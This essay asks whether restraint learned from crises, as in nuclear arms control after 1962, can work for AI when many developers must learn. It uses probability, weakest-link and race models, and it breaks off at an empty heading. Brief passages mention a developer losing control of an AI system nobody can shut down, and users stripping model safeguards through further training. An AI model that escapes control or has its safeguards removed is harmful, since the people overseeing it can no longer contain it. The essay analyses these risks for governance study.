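# Can Restraint Learned from Crises Work for AI When Many Actors Must Learn? The Comparison with Nuclear Weapons

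## The argument: a few governments learned, many AI developers must

Comparisons between artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear weapons became common after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Both technologies have civilian and military uses, great powers compete over both, and some specialists think that either could kill people on a global scale. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and a common explanation is that this is partly due to fear. In 1962 two governments came close to destroying each other, and within a year they agreed on limits they had failed to reach since the mid-1950s. Some people hope that AI will follow the same course, and that an accident or a narrow escape will frighten the people in charge into taking more care.

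How reasonable that hope is depends partly on how many actors are in charge. An *actor* here is any government, firm or developer that decides for itself whether to build, release or restrain a dangerous technology. *Restraint* is an actor's choice to slow, limit or safeguard what it could otherwise do. *Crisis-driven learning* is a lasting change in an actor's beliefs and practices caused by a disaster or near-disaster. A company that stops work for a month after an accident and then carries on as before has shown restraint but has not learned in this sense.

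### From Hiroshima to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba, and for two weeks the two governments were close to nuclear war. According to the U.S. State Department's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, the White House and the Kremlin handled the crisis with little input from their bureaucracies. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct link between Washington and Moscow, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear test explosions above ground, under water and in space. The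 same three governments and more than 50 others signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 1 July 1968, as the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) recounts. States without nuclear weapons that join the treaty promise never to acquire them. It took effect in March 1970 and has 190 parties, by the count in the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*.

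The dates of the agreements are easier to establish than whether the crisis caused them. Drafts of a hotline had existed since 1954, and PNND, a network of parliamentarians who work for nuclear disarmament, credits the Cuban crisis with the final push. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) reports that the Soviet Union first proposed a test ban in 1955, and that from late 1958 the three governments that then had the bomb refrained from full-scale tests for nearly three years. The best evidence that the crisis mattered is that the Soviet Union changed its answer. In September 1961 it refused an offer from Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, to ban atmospheric tests without inspections. In July 1963 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted much the same ban, and the negotiators finished the treaty in ten days. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the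 US Atomic Energy Commission at the time, recalled that the crisis left Kennedy "more passionately devoted to arms control than any president I have known" (quoted by the Nuclear Museum).

The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed the crisis less closely. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA 2008), which inspects civilian nuclear material, negotiators took up the question in 1964 and needed four years. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that it is too simple to say the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. Several leading figures of the early nuclear age believed they could not stop it, and governments took more than a decade after the war to found the first international nuclear authority.

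### Who builds advanced AI

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or *weights*. A developer sets the weights by training the program on data, using thousands of specialised chips. A *frontier developer* is an organisation whose best model is among the most capable in existence. A *near-frontier developer* trails the frontier by months rather than years. Some developers in each group publish the weights of their models. Anyone with enough hardware can run or alter such an *open-weight model*, and nobody can recall it. The *catch-up time* for a capability is how long other developers, or open-weight models, take to reach it after it first appears.

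Private firms build most AI, while states have so far mostly funded it, bought it, regulated it or restricted the trade in chips. Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, make private development their leading contrast with the bomb, which governments developed. They name Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and a few smaller startups as far ahead of any comparable government effort. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, cite a tally for 2023 in which firms built 51 notable models and governments built two.

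### The argument in five steps

The case against relying on crises runs as follows.

1. Nuclear restraint followed crises.
2. Only a few governments had to learn from them.
3. Many actors build advanced AI.
4. One actor that fails to learn may be enough for disaster.
5. So restraint that depends on crises is less likely to work for AI than it was for nuclear weapons.

Historians use letters, memoirs and the dates on which governments changed position to show that restraint followed crises. This evidence can establish the order of events and sometimes the motives, but not what Washington and Moscow would have agreed to without the Cuban missile crisis.

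The claim that only a few governments had to learn is also historical, and more open to dispute. Kissinger and Allison treat the United States and the Soviet Union as duopolists with a common interest in keeping the technology from others. Yet Vermeer (2024) points out in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, that dozens of states have been able to build or acquire nuclear weapons and only ten have done so. One of the ten, South Africa, later dismantled its arsenal. If the others held back because the superpowers controlled the materials, offered protection or applied pressure, then a few governments learned and the rest went along. If they held back because they had drawn their own conclusions, a large group has already managed restraint once, and the contrast with AI is much weaker.

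Counting developers and measuring how long others take to catch up are two ways to test whether many actors build advanced AI. The answer depends on what is counted. In 2023 Kissinger and Allison counted two AI superpowers, because only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. A year later, Klyman and Piliero saw development spread over tens of firms and countries. Both descriptions can be true, and if the two governments imposed a *common rule*, a limit that binds every actor at once, on the firms within their reach, far fewer actors would have to learn. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which applies game theory to labour markets and AI, counts AI laboratories, technology companies, universities, nations and open-source communities as separate players, and concludes that coordination among them is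 structurally harder than it was for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that when many actors develop AI, any one of them could cause disaster. This is a *weakest-link problem*, in which the actor that does least sets the outcome for all. No catastrophe from AI exists to measure, so the evidence consists of models, laboratory experiments with groups of people and reasoning about what AI systems could do. *The Tragedy of Productivity* assumes this claim. It considers only systems that approach or exceed human-level general intelligence, and supposes that without adequate safety measures they endanger everyone's existence. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) give a reason for doubt in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They argue that even the crudest nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas the strategic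 value of AI rises gradually with performance. If the danger also rises gradually, a careless developer some way behind the leaders may do limited damage, and others may learn from it. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could change this, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven.

Holdouts did not spoil the nuclear test ban. France went on testing above ground until 1974 and China until 1980, but Kimball and Boese still judge that the ban achieved its makers' main aim, a large cut in radioactive fallout. Fallout accumulates with each test, so two holdouts could undo only part of the gain. But a single launched missile, or a single AI system that its makers could not control, might be enough to defeat the purpose of everyone else's restraint.

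The conclusion follows from the four premises only if actors learn more or less separately. They might instead all learn together from one event, or copy one another. Where this *shared learning* is strong, the number of actors matters much less. Probability theory, the record of industries in which many firms faced the same disaster, and the conduct of AI developers after the incidents of 2026 all bear on how strong it is.

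### Three effects of number

Writers on AI often group at least three difficulties under the phrase "too many actors," though these can occur separately.

Each additional independent developer is another organisation that must learn from a crisis, and it may instead ignore the crisis or conclude that the same thing could never happen there. This would be true even if the developers did not compete with each other.

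Competition makes restraint harder even for an actor that has already learned from a crisis. A firm may take the crisis seriously and still carry on, because it expects a rival to take the customers or military advantage it gives up. Kissinger and Allison see AI companies in this kind of struggle and expect them to give national interests too little weight. But competition can also be fierce between only two rivals. The American and Soviet arsenals together passed 60,000 weapons at their height. In a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues (2022), closely matched competitors pose particular dangers. Adding a tenth developer far behind the leaders may barely change the pressure on them.

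The remaining effect is that each additional organisation holding a dangerous model creates another opportunity for someone to steal, leak or publish it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread easily once someone releases the weights. Klyman and Piliero add that users can remove a model's safeguards at little cost by training it further on dangerous data. A single developer can therefore decide for everyone by publishing its weights.

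Enriched uranium and plutonium were a *choke point* for nuclear governments, a scarce input through which they could control many actors by controlling a few. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but Horowitz and Kahn doubt that they will work as well. They concede that three companies dominate the supply (Nvidia designs the chips, TSMC makes them, and ASML builds the machines TSMC uses), but they cite reports of large-scale smuggling to China and expect Chinese firms to catch up eventually.

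The three effects call for different remedies. Merging all its AI firms into one would leave a government with fewer organisations to persuade and no domestic race, but it would not prevent proliferation if the merged firm published its weights. Strict secrecy in every laboratory would block routes for proliferation but would not change the race.

### What the analogy is good for

The argument rests on a difference between nuclear weapons and AI, so one may ask whether we can still learn anything from the analogy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and sorts them by the problem they address.

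Some researchers study the early years of a transformative technology. Their favourite case is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to hand dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one study attributes the rejection to a belief that the plan would cement American dominance. Others work on international security and strategy, and adapt ideas such as deterrence. A third group examines international institutions and agreements, especially the proposal for an "IAEA for AI". Critics of that proposal point to the IAEA's trouble with enforcement, the difficulty of monitoring software and the prominence of non-state actors in AI. The last group studies domestic safety regulation, including licensing, liability law and accident reporting. Hatz finds this group quite optimistic, which fits the argument that restraint is harder when many actors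 must learn it, since a single regulator can bind every firm in a country.

Hatz concludes that the analogy is useful even where the two domains differ. It supplies concepts for describing strategic rivalry, widens the range of policies people are willing to discuss, and offers cautionary lessons, including the finding that a policy that succeeded for nuclear weapons would probably fail for AI. The five-step argument is a cautionary lesson of this kind, so objections like those of Horowitz and Kahn, who think the nuclear framework is misleading because AI is much harder to confine, support it more than they weaken it. However, Hatz's review left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, which probably tilts her sample towards people who find the analogy useful. She also repeats a warning from Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) that nuclear history is a sample of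 one.

Vermeer partly avoids that last problem by comparing nuclear technology with the Internet, encryption software and genetic engineering. He compares them on four characteristics that affect how well anyone can govern them. His entries for genetic engineering describe the mid-1970s.

| Technology | Safety or security risks | Civilian and military uses | High barriers to entry | Physical assets to control |
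|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Internet | No | Yes | Falling over time | Yes |
| Encryption software | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Barriers to entry largely determine the number of actors, which has no column of its own. Vermeer thinks nuclear-style governance could suit AI if dangerous systems stay expensive and depend on hardware that governments can monitor. If they become cheap to build and remain dangerous, he sees genetic engineering as a model and encryption as a warning. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption for about two decades. The controls probably slowed its spread, but motivated users still obtained it, and American software firms lost business to foreign competitors.

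Genetic engineering is the closest thing in Vermeer's study to a test of whether the number of actors matters. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, worried that altered microbes might cause cancer, and agreed to halt certain experiments. They acted on a risk they foresaw, before anyone had died. Laboratories everywhere complied until about 140 participants at the 1975 Asilomar conference, including five Soviet scientists, set the conditions for resuming. When CRISPR-Cas9, a far more precise editing tool, made it possible to alter human embryos, scientists again called for a moratorium. In 2018 a researcher in China announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies, and colleagues who knew of the work had not stopped him. Vermeer credits the earlier success partly to a relatively small community with shared norms, and notes that the later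 debate involved many more parties. He also notes that the later debate was more about ethics than technical safety and involved larger commercial interests, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

Vermeer applies the lesson to the 2023 open letter that asked AI developers to pause their largest experiments. Many of the signatories ignored it. He suggests that the result might be different after an incident that made the public starkly aware of catastrophic risk, but that even then a pause might work only if the parties had organisations they trusted to turn their alarm into agreed rules.

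## How the odds that every actor learns change with their number

If one actor that fails to learn is enough to cause disaster, every actor has to learn restraint from crises, and the chance of that falls as the number of actors grows. How fast it falls depends on whether the actors learn separately or together. Whether this decline matters depends on the kind of danger.

### Actors that learn separately

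Suppose each of *n* actors has the same probability, *q*, of learning from a crisis. Suppose also that they learn independently, so that whether one learns doesn't change the probability that another does. The probability that two actors both learn is then *q* × *q*. A third actor multiplies this by *q* again, so the probability that all *n* learn is *q*ⁿ.

If *q* is 95%, two actors both learn 90% of the time. Nine actors, the number of states that now have nuclear weapons, all learn 63% of the time. Thirty actors, a round figure for a world in which many firms and states build advanced AI, all learn 21% of the time. The odds fall because each added actor is another that could miss the lesson, even though the actors in the larger groups are no more reckless than the original two.

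The same formula gives the *q* that each actor needs for a 90% chance that everyone learns. It is 94.9% in a group of two, 98.8% in a group of nine, and 99.6% in a group of thirty. Each actor's chance of missing the lesson can therefore be no more than about 1 in 20 in a pair and about 1 in 285 in a group of thirty.

Crises can recur, which improves the odds. If a second crisis gave each actor that had not yet learned another 95% chance of learning, the probability that all thirty had learned after two crises would be 93%. But everyone would have to survive the first crisis, and an actor that has already ignored one warning is probably harder to teach than the average actor.

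### Actors that learn together

The assumption that actors learn independently is convenient but probably false. AI developers see the same headlines and answer to some of the same regulators, so a crisis that alarms one will tend to alarm the rest.

Suppose crises vary but the average stays at 95%. Four crises in five are stark and convince nearly everyone, so each actor learns with probability 0.99. One in five is ambiguous, and each actor learns with probability 0.79. An actor picked at random still learns 95% of the time, because 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.79 = 0.95. But the chance that all thirty learn is now 0.8 × 0.99³⁰ + 0.2 × 0.79³⁰, or 59%.

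| Number of actors | All learn, if separately | All learn, if partly together | All learn, if wholly together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 91% | 95% |
| 9 | 63% | 75% | 95% |
| 30 | 21% | 59% | 95% |

In the last column, a crisis teaches either everyone or no one, so the number of actors makes no difference. The middle column is more realistic. In that column, shared learning helps a group of thirty almost as much as cutting it to nine separate learners, who would all learn 63% of the time. Spreading the lessons of an accident may therefore help about as much as a large cut in the number of developers, and it is probably easier.

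Shared learning does not reduce the average number of holdouts, though. Thirty actors who learn 95% of the time leave 1.5 holdouts on average, whether they learn separately or together. Shared learning only concentrates the holdouts after ambiguous crises, which leave 6.3 on average, compared with 0.3 after stark ones. This is an improvement if one holdout does as much damage as six, but not if damage grows in proportion to the number of holdouts.

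Actors who learn together can also miss the same lesson or have the same accident. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, cites a warning that AI agents built partly from the same components could share weaknesses and ways of failing. It found only six papers that connect the two fields on such collective risks. An accident at one firm is good evidence for other developers who use the same component, but the flaw might also strike all of them before anyone has had time to learn.

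Regulators are one way actors learn from other actors' accidents. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Three Mile Island, the partial meltdown of an American reactor in 1979, which led first to safety improvements within the United States and only later contributed to international standards. The paper describes a similar path from local incidents to wider rules in aviation and food safety. These historical sketches are brief, but they suggest that lessons spread first within one regulator's territory and more slowly across borders, so an AI developer in another country could be the last to learn.

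Self-interest can also encourage restraint. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation, which gives each firm a stake in the others' conduct. But that stake does not make any one firm pay for precautions that protect them all, and Trout counts this among the industry's collective action problems. He proposes insurance as a remedy because insurers can audit a firm's risk management, enforce safety codes, refuse cover and spread good practice among their clients. Insurers have also underpriced risks to win market share and encouraged box-ticking, so he favours a specialised insurer, ideally owned by its members, to cover a few major developers for catastrophes. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though he states that it did not fund the research.

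An actor that knows a lesson may still not act on it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It calls for information sharing even among competitors, but adds that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. If that is right, *q* for AI developers depends less on whether they hear about accidents than on whether anything obliges them to act.

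### Which dangers one actor can cause

Economists have a model for cases where the least careful actor decides the outcome for everyone. A public good, such as a flood wall or clean air, benefits people whether or not they helped to provide it. The usual theory adds up what each person contributes. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985) instead defines the *weakest-link* case as *X* = min *xᵢ*, where *X* is the amount available to the community and *xᵢ* is the contribution of individual *i*. If each household builds the flood wall in front of its own land, the wall protects the community only as well as its lowest stretch. In the opposite, *best-shot* case, *X* equals the largest contribution.

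Suppose three developers put 9, 8 and 1 units of effort into safety. The community gets 18 units if efforts add up, 9 if only the best counts, and 1 if only the worst counts. If the most careful developer adds 5 units, these become 23, 14 and 1.

*Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) applies these distinctions to states. One capable country could deflect an asteroid for everyone. Polio can return from the one country that fails to eliminate it. Slowing climate change depends on the combined cuts of many countries. A separate chapter covers mutual restraint, which Barrett describes as "agreeing what states ought not to do". Much of what people ask of AI developers is this kind of restraint, because they want developers not to train or release something. If one release is enough to do the harm, the outcome depends on the least restrained developer, which makes this a weakest-link problem.

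In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, de Neufville (2021) summarises a review he wrote with Seth Baum and notes that the difficulty of cooperation depends partly on the structure of the problem. Blomquist and colleagues sort safety work into three cases by whose participation it needs. Common testing standards need broad participation, basic monitoring is needed wherever anyone develops or deploys AI, and a breakthrough in proving that software behaves as intended might need only one successful team. Dangers can be sorted in the same way, with different results.

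If a developer loses control of a system so capable that nobody can shut it down or contain it, the precautions of every other developer make no difference. This is a pure weakest-link problem, but it involves only the developers able to build such a system. A firm well behind the frontier becomes part of the problem when it reaches that level of capability. If other actors can contain the runaway system, the outcome depends more on the best defender than on the worst developer.

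Misuse of open-weight models has a similar structure. A criminal or terrorist can use the most dangerous model anyone has published, however many other developers keep theirs private. The links here are the developers whose models would give misusers something they could not get elsewhere. Once one such model is public, a second of the same ability adds little harm. If the hard part of an attack is something the model doesn't provide, such as materials or laboratory skill, even the most careless release may not lead to catastrophe.

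The harms from fraud, spam and routine break-ins to computer systems mostly add up across developers. If 28 of 30 equally large developers stop their models from helping fraudsters, most of the harm from those models disappears, and banks and police can cope with more of what remains. Fraudsters may move to the two careless developers, which would reduce the gain but not eliminate it. Defence can even be a best-shot case, since one researcher who finds and repairs a software flaw protects everyone who installs the repair.

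Premise 4, that one actor's failure to learn may be enough for disaster, therefore holds when that actor can cause very large harm that others cannot stop or contain and nobody can undo. It fails when the actor cannot yet cause such harm, when defenders can absorb it, or when a stronger actor can step in, such as a government with authority over a careless firm. A danger can also move from one category to the other, as cyberattacks would if a society that could absorb them until then faced an attacker able to disable a service it cannot do without.

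One advantage of weakest-link problems is that they discourage free riding, because an actor that does less than the others lowers the total to its own level. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) therefore predicted the least free riding in weakest-link games and the most in best-shot games, and its experiments supported the prediction. This is somewhat reassuring about AI, but a developer convinced that its own system is safe will not feel the incentive to do its share.

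### The unilateralist's curse

So far, the actor that goes ahead has been one that failed to learn. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that a group can go wrong even if every member is careful and wants the best for everyone. They imagine several actors who could each take a step that would affect all of them. Each actor estimates the step's value to the common good and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Because estimates contain errors, a harmful step still happens if a single actor overestimates its value enough to think it beneficial.

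One of their examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep the secret. Staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, then pieced the mechanism together and published it, because they believed that secrecy kept the public from scrutinizing nuclear policy. They did not want more countries to have the bomb, but they judged that the benefit of publishing outweighed that harm.

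In the model, the true value of the step is *V*\*, and each actor's estimate is *V*\* plus a random error. Suppose *V*\* is −2 and the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. An actor goes ahead wrongly only if its error is larger than +2, which has a probability *p* of 2.3%. The chance that at least one of *n* actors does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is the earlier formula with 1 − *p* in place of *q*. This chance is 4.5% for 2 actors, 19% for 9 and 50% for 30. For a less harmful step, with a true value of −1, it is about 50% with four actors.

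The same thirty actors would do very well if they pooled their judgments. If nine of them took a majority vote, and their errors were independent, they would approve the harmful step less than once in a million times. Bostrom and colleagues contrast their result with Condorcet's jury theorem, according to which the average judgment of a reasonably competent group improves as the group grows. When anyone can act alone, the outcome depends instead on the highest estimate, which gets worse as the group grows.

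A crisis can also weaken the curse by giving everyone better evidence. If it halved the typical error in the example, a wrong decision would require an error of four standard deviations, and the chance that at least one of thirty actors made one would fall from 50% to about 0.1%. This result depends heavily on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve, which makes extreme errors very rare. Real organisations may make extreme errors more often.

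Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which an actor who could go ahead alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe several ways to comply, each with drawbacks.

Actors can share their data and reasoning, but this takes time, and they may not know who else could act. Sometimes the information itself is dangerous to share. People also keep disagreeing after full discussion.

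An actor can instead allow for the curse privately by asking what the step is probably worth if no other actor favours it, just as a sensible bidder at an auction remembers that the winner has often overpaid. In one version of the model, the true value and the errors in actors' estimates both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Someone acting alone should then go ahead on any estimate above zero, while each of two actors should wait for an estimate of 0.54, and each of four for an estimate of 1. This needs no communication but does require a rough idea of how many others there are, and the paper expresses doubt that people can usually do such reasoning in practice.

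Actors can also keep their own opinions but defer to the group when they act, by following existing law, holding a vote, or imagining how a vote would go. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if there is no international rule and each actor follows its own country's law, the curse reappears between countries, and the country with the most favourable view is the most likely to allow the step. This matters a great deal for AI. Some actors may also lack the means to act because they once judged the project unwise, and a vote that leaves them out favours the optimists. An AI company that stopped building frontier models out of caution, for example, would lose its vote.

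Requiring unanimity does not solve the problem, because the unilateralist's curse also applies when any one member can block a good step. Bostrom and colleagues mention treaties that every signatory must ratify and the veto in the United Nations Security Council. By the same arithmetic, if a treaty is worth +2 and thirty governments must all approve it, there is a 50% chance that at least one misjudges it and refuses. More actors therefore make a harmful release more likely. They also make it harder to agree on a common rule against it, unless the rule can take effect without everyone's agreement.

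The main objection is that defiance has often done good. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. They concede that history does not clearly favour conformity, but reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures. They add that past societies were perhaps so deferential that a bias towards acting alone partly corrected them, which would be less true of science today. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, builds on their concession about history.

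The objection is strong against a general rule of conformity, but weaker where a mistake would be irreversible and very large, because many useful acts of defiance cannot make up for one such mistake. Few of history's mavericks could have done harm on that scale. However, the model assumes the harm, while the people who most need persuading are those who think that a particular AI system is not dangerous.

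### Unknown odds and unequal actors

Nobody knows *q*, and the nuclear record offers, at best, two governments out of two that learned from the Cuban crisis. Suppose we start by treating every value of *q* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and assume that *q* is the same for all actors. After two successes in two attempts, the chance that the next two actors both learn is 60%, and the chance that the next thirty all learn is 3 in 33, or about 9%. These figures depend on the starting assumption, and on treating the leaders of 1962 and the directors of an AI company as the same kind of learner.

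Actors also differ, and the chance that all of them learn cannot exceed the chance that the least teachable one does. If one of thirty developers has only an even chance of learning, the group has at most an even chance, however likely the other 29 are to learn. But many of the thirty may be unable to cause a catastrophe. If only three could, the relevant *n* is 3, and at a *q* of 95% the chance that all three learn is 86%.

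The formulas also leave out competition. In them, an actor that has learned acts on the lesson whatever its rivals do. *The Tragedy of Productivity* credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the point that, as a group grows, each member gains less from its own restraint, while the temptation to abandon it stays the same.

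## Models of competing developers deciding whether to slow down

Competition can stop a developer from acting on a lesson it has already learned. Economists model this as a game and look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for every player. In models of AI races, developers often take risks that all of them would prefer to avoid.

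### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first true AI, which is assumed to be extremely powerful. The paper appeared in a journal in 2016, and later work has often built on its model.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds AI first. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If another team succeeds, a loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, talent and resources mostly decide the race, so a team gains little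 by reducing safety.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case lowering its safety adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). With more teams, each is less likely to win, so the added risk matters less to it. If *µ* and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

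If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the strongest team wins and takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. More teams usually mean a smaller lead, so with the same values of *µ* and *e*, the chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams were always safest when they knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own.

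More teams can also reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks that strong ones do not need to take, and adding teams makes it more likely that a strong one wins. When *µ* is 10 and *e* is 1, the formula gives a 1.3% chance of disaster with two teams and 0.5% with five. But when *µ* is 1, adding teams raises the danger even if each team knows only its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and think that splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

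Reducing enmity can lower risk as much as reducing the number of teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes, which narrows the gap between winning and losing. If firms pledged half the prize and valued the donations as highly as winning, the effective enmity would halve. Where capabilities are public and matter little, that would exactly offset the added risk of going from two teams to five.

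The model's main weakness is its assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This suits a race in which the first AI changes everything, but not a world in which several developers release dangerous systems. The teams also choose their precautions only once, so no team can make slowing down conditional on others doing the same.

### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer model, in which firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. The industry's total resources are fixed. When they are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share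 of its resources into speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner, and its arrival is more likely to be catastrophic.

In the model, a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected payoff is negative, yet the firms still race. Dziuda explains in a 2026 article by UChicago Harris, the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe would harm a firm that had dropped out as well as those still racing, so each firm might as well stay in and hope to win.

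More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they increase or reduce the danger depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. According to UChicago Harris, firms with few competitors may use more resources to improve safety as well as capability. A government that limited computing power could therefore make an industry with few firms more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A credible promise by one firm to be more cautious can also help, because its rivals should respond by slowing down.

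*The Suicide Region* (2025), which applies the financial theory of investment options to AI, raises a more direct problem for learning from crises. In its model, firms also race when the expected value is negative. A shared catastrophe would harm each firm equally whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out when a firm compares leading with following. Accidents short of extinction do not slow the race, because the winner still takes everything. The paper's remedy is legal liability large enough to make the responsible firm bear the harm of a catastrophe. On this account, a crisis could help by leading legislators to impose liability, even if it persuaded no developer to slow down.

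The result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues depends heavily on the assumption of a fixed pool, which fits a world in which developers compete for the same chips and researchers. But a new developer may bring money that would not otherwise have gone into AI, and might spend some of it on safety. The critical number is also hard to apply because it depends on how much firms expect to gain from AGI and how likely they think a catastrophe is, and firms disagree about both.

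### Two firms that can respond to each other

Developers can watch their rivals and change speed. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a development speed from 0 to 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g*, slower than a firm's top speed. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities stay at or below the threshold. If either firm goes above it, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and going further above it never lowers the risk. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrink at the lower rate *β* as its rival's rises.

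The paper compares *racing*, in which both firms always go at full speed, with *pacing*, in which tied firms advance along the safety threshold and a leader may wait for its rival. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a summary measure of how dangerous a race would be.

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
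- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

When the hazard is low, a firm that abandons pacing faces the same danger as if both firms had raced and earns at least as much, so it has no reason to hold back. At intermediate hazard, both firms would prefer to pace together, but a firm that slows alone only loses its lead to a rival that keeps going. At high hazard, a leader gains by pausing briefly even if its rival never slows, because the safer period is worth more than the lost lead.

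Suppose that *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Two firms that put the hazard at 0.4 will race. If an accident persuades both that it is 0.9, slowing down together becomes an equilibrium, but racing remains one too. Each firm then also needs a reason to expect the other to slow down, which a public commitment or direct contact between their leaders might provide. If the accident persuades both that the hazard is above 1, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

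Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the risk. If the accident in this example convinced only one firm of the risk and the other kept racing, the first firm's best response would still be to race. Even with only two actors, a crisis may not change behaviour unless both learn from it.

A leader keeps racing if capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, because waiting would give up too much growth and still expose it to the danger in the meantime. A crisis is therefore more useful if it comes before safety has fallen far behind. Faster safety progress also favours pacing. With *g* at 0.9 in the same example, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. The hazard of a race may also fall, but Fudenberg and Koh show that it falls proportionally no faster than the cutoffs.

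Secrecy makes pacing harder. If firms can see and earn money from a rival's model only after a delay, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. At intermediate hazard, pacing may then be possible only if the delay is short. At high hazard, pacing is possible with any delay, but racing is again an equilibrium too. Ignorance was safest in Armstrong's model because teams act once and can use information about rivals only to decide how many corners to cut. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to check that a rival is keeping its side of a bargain.

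A weakness of the model is that it has only two firms. A third firm that never slowed down would probably give the others the same reason to race that a single rival that refuses to slow down does. The paper also counts only lost profits as the cost of disaster. Firms that cared about the harm to society would find it easier to slow down.

### The price of one month's delay

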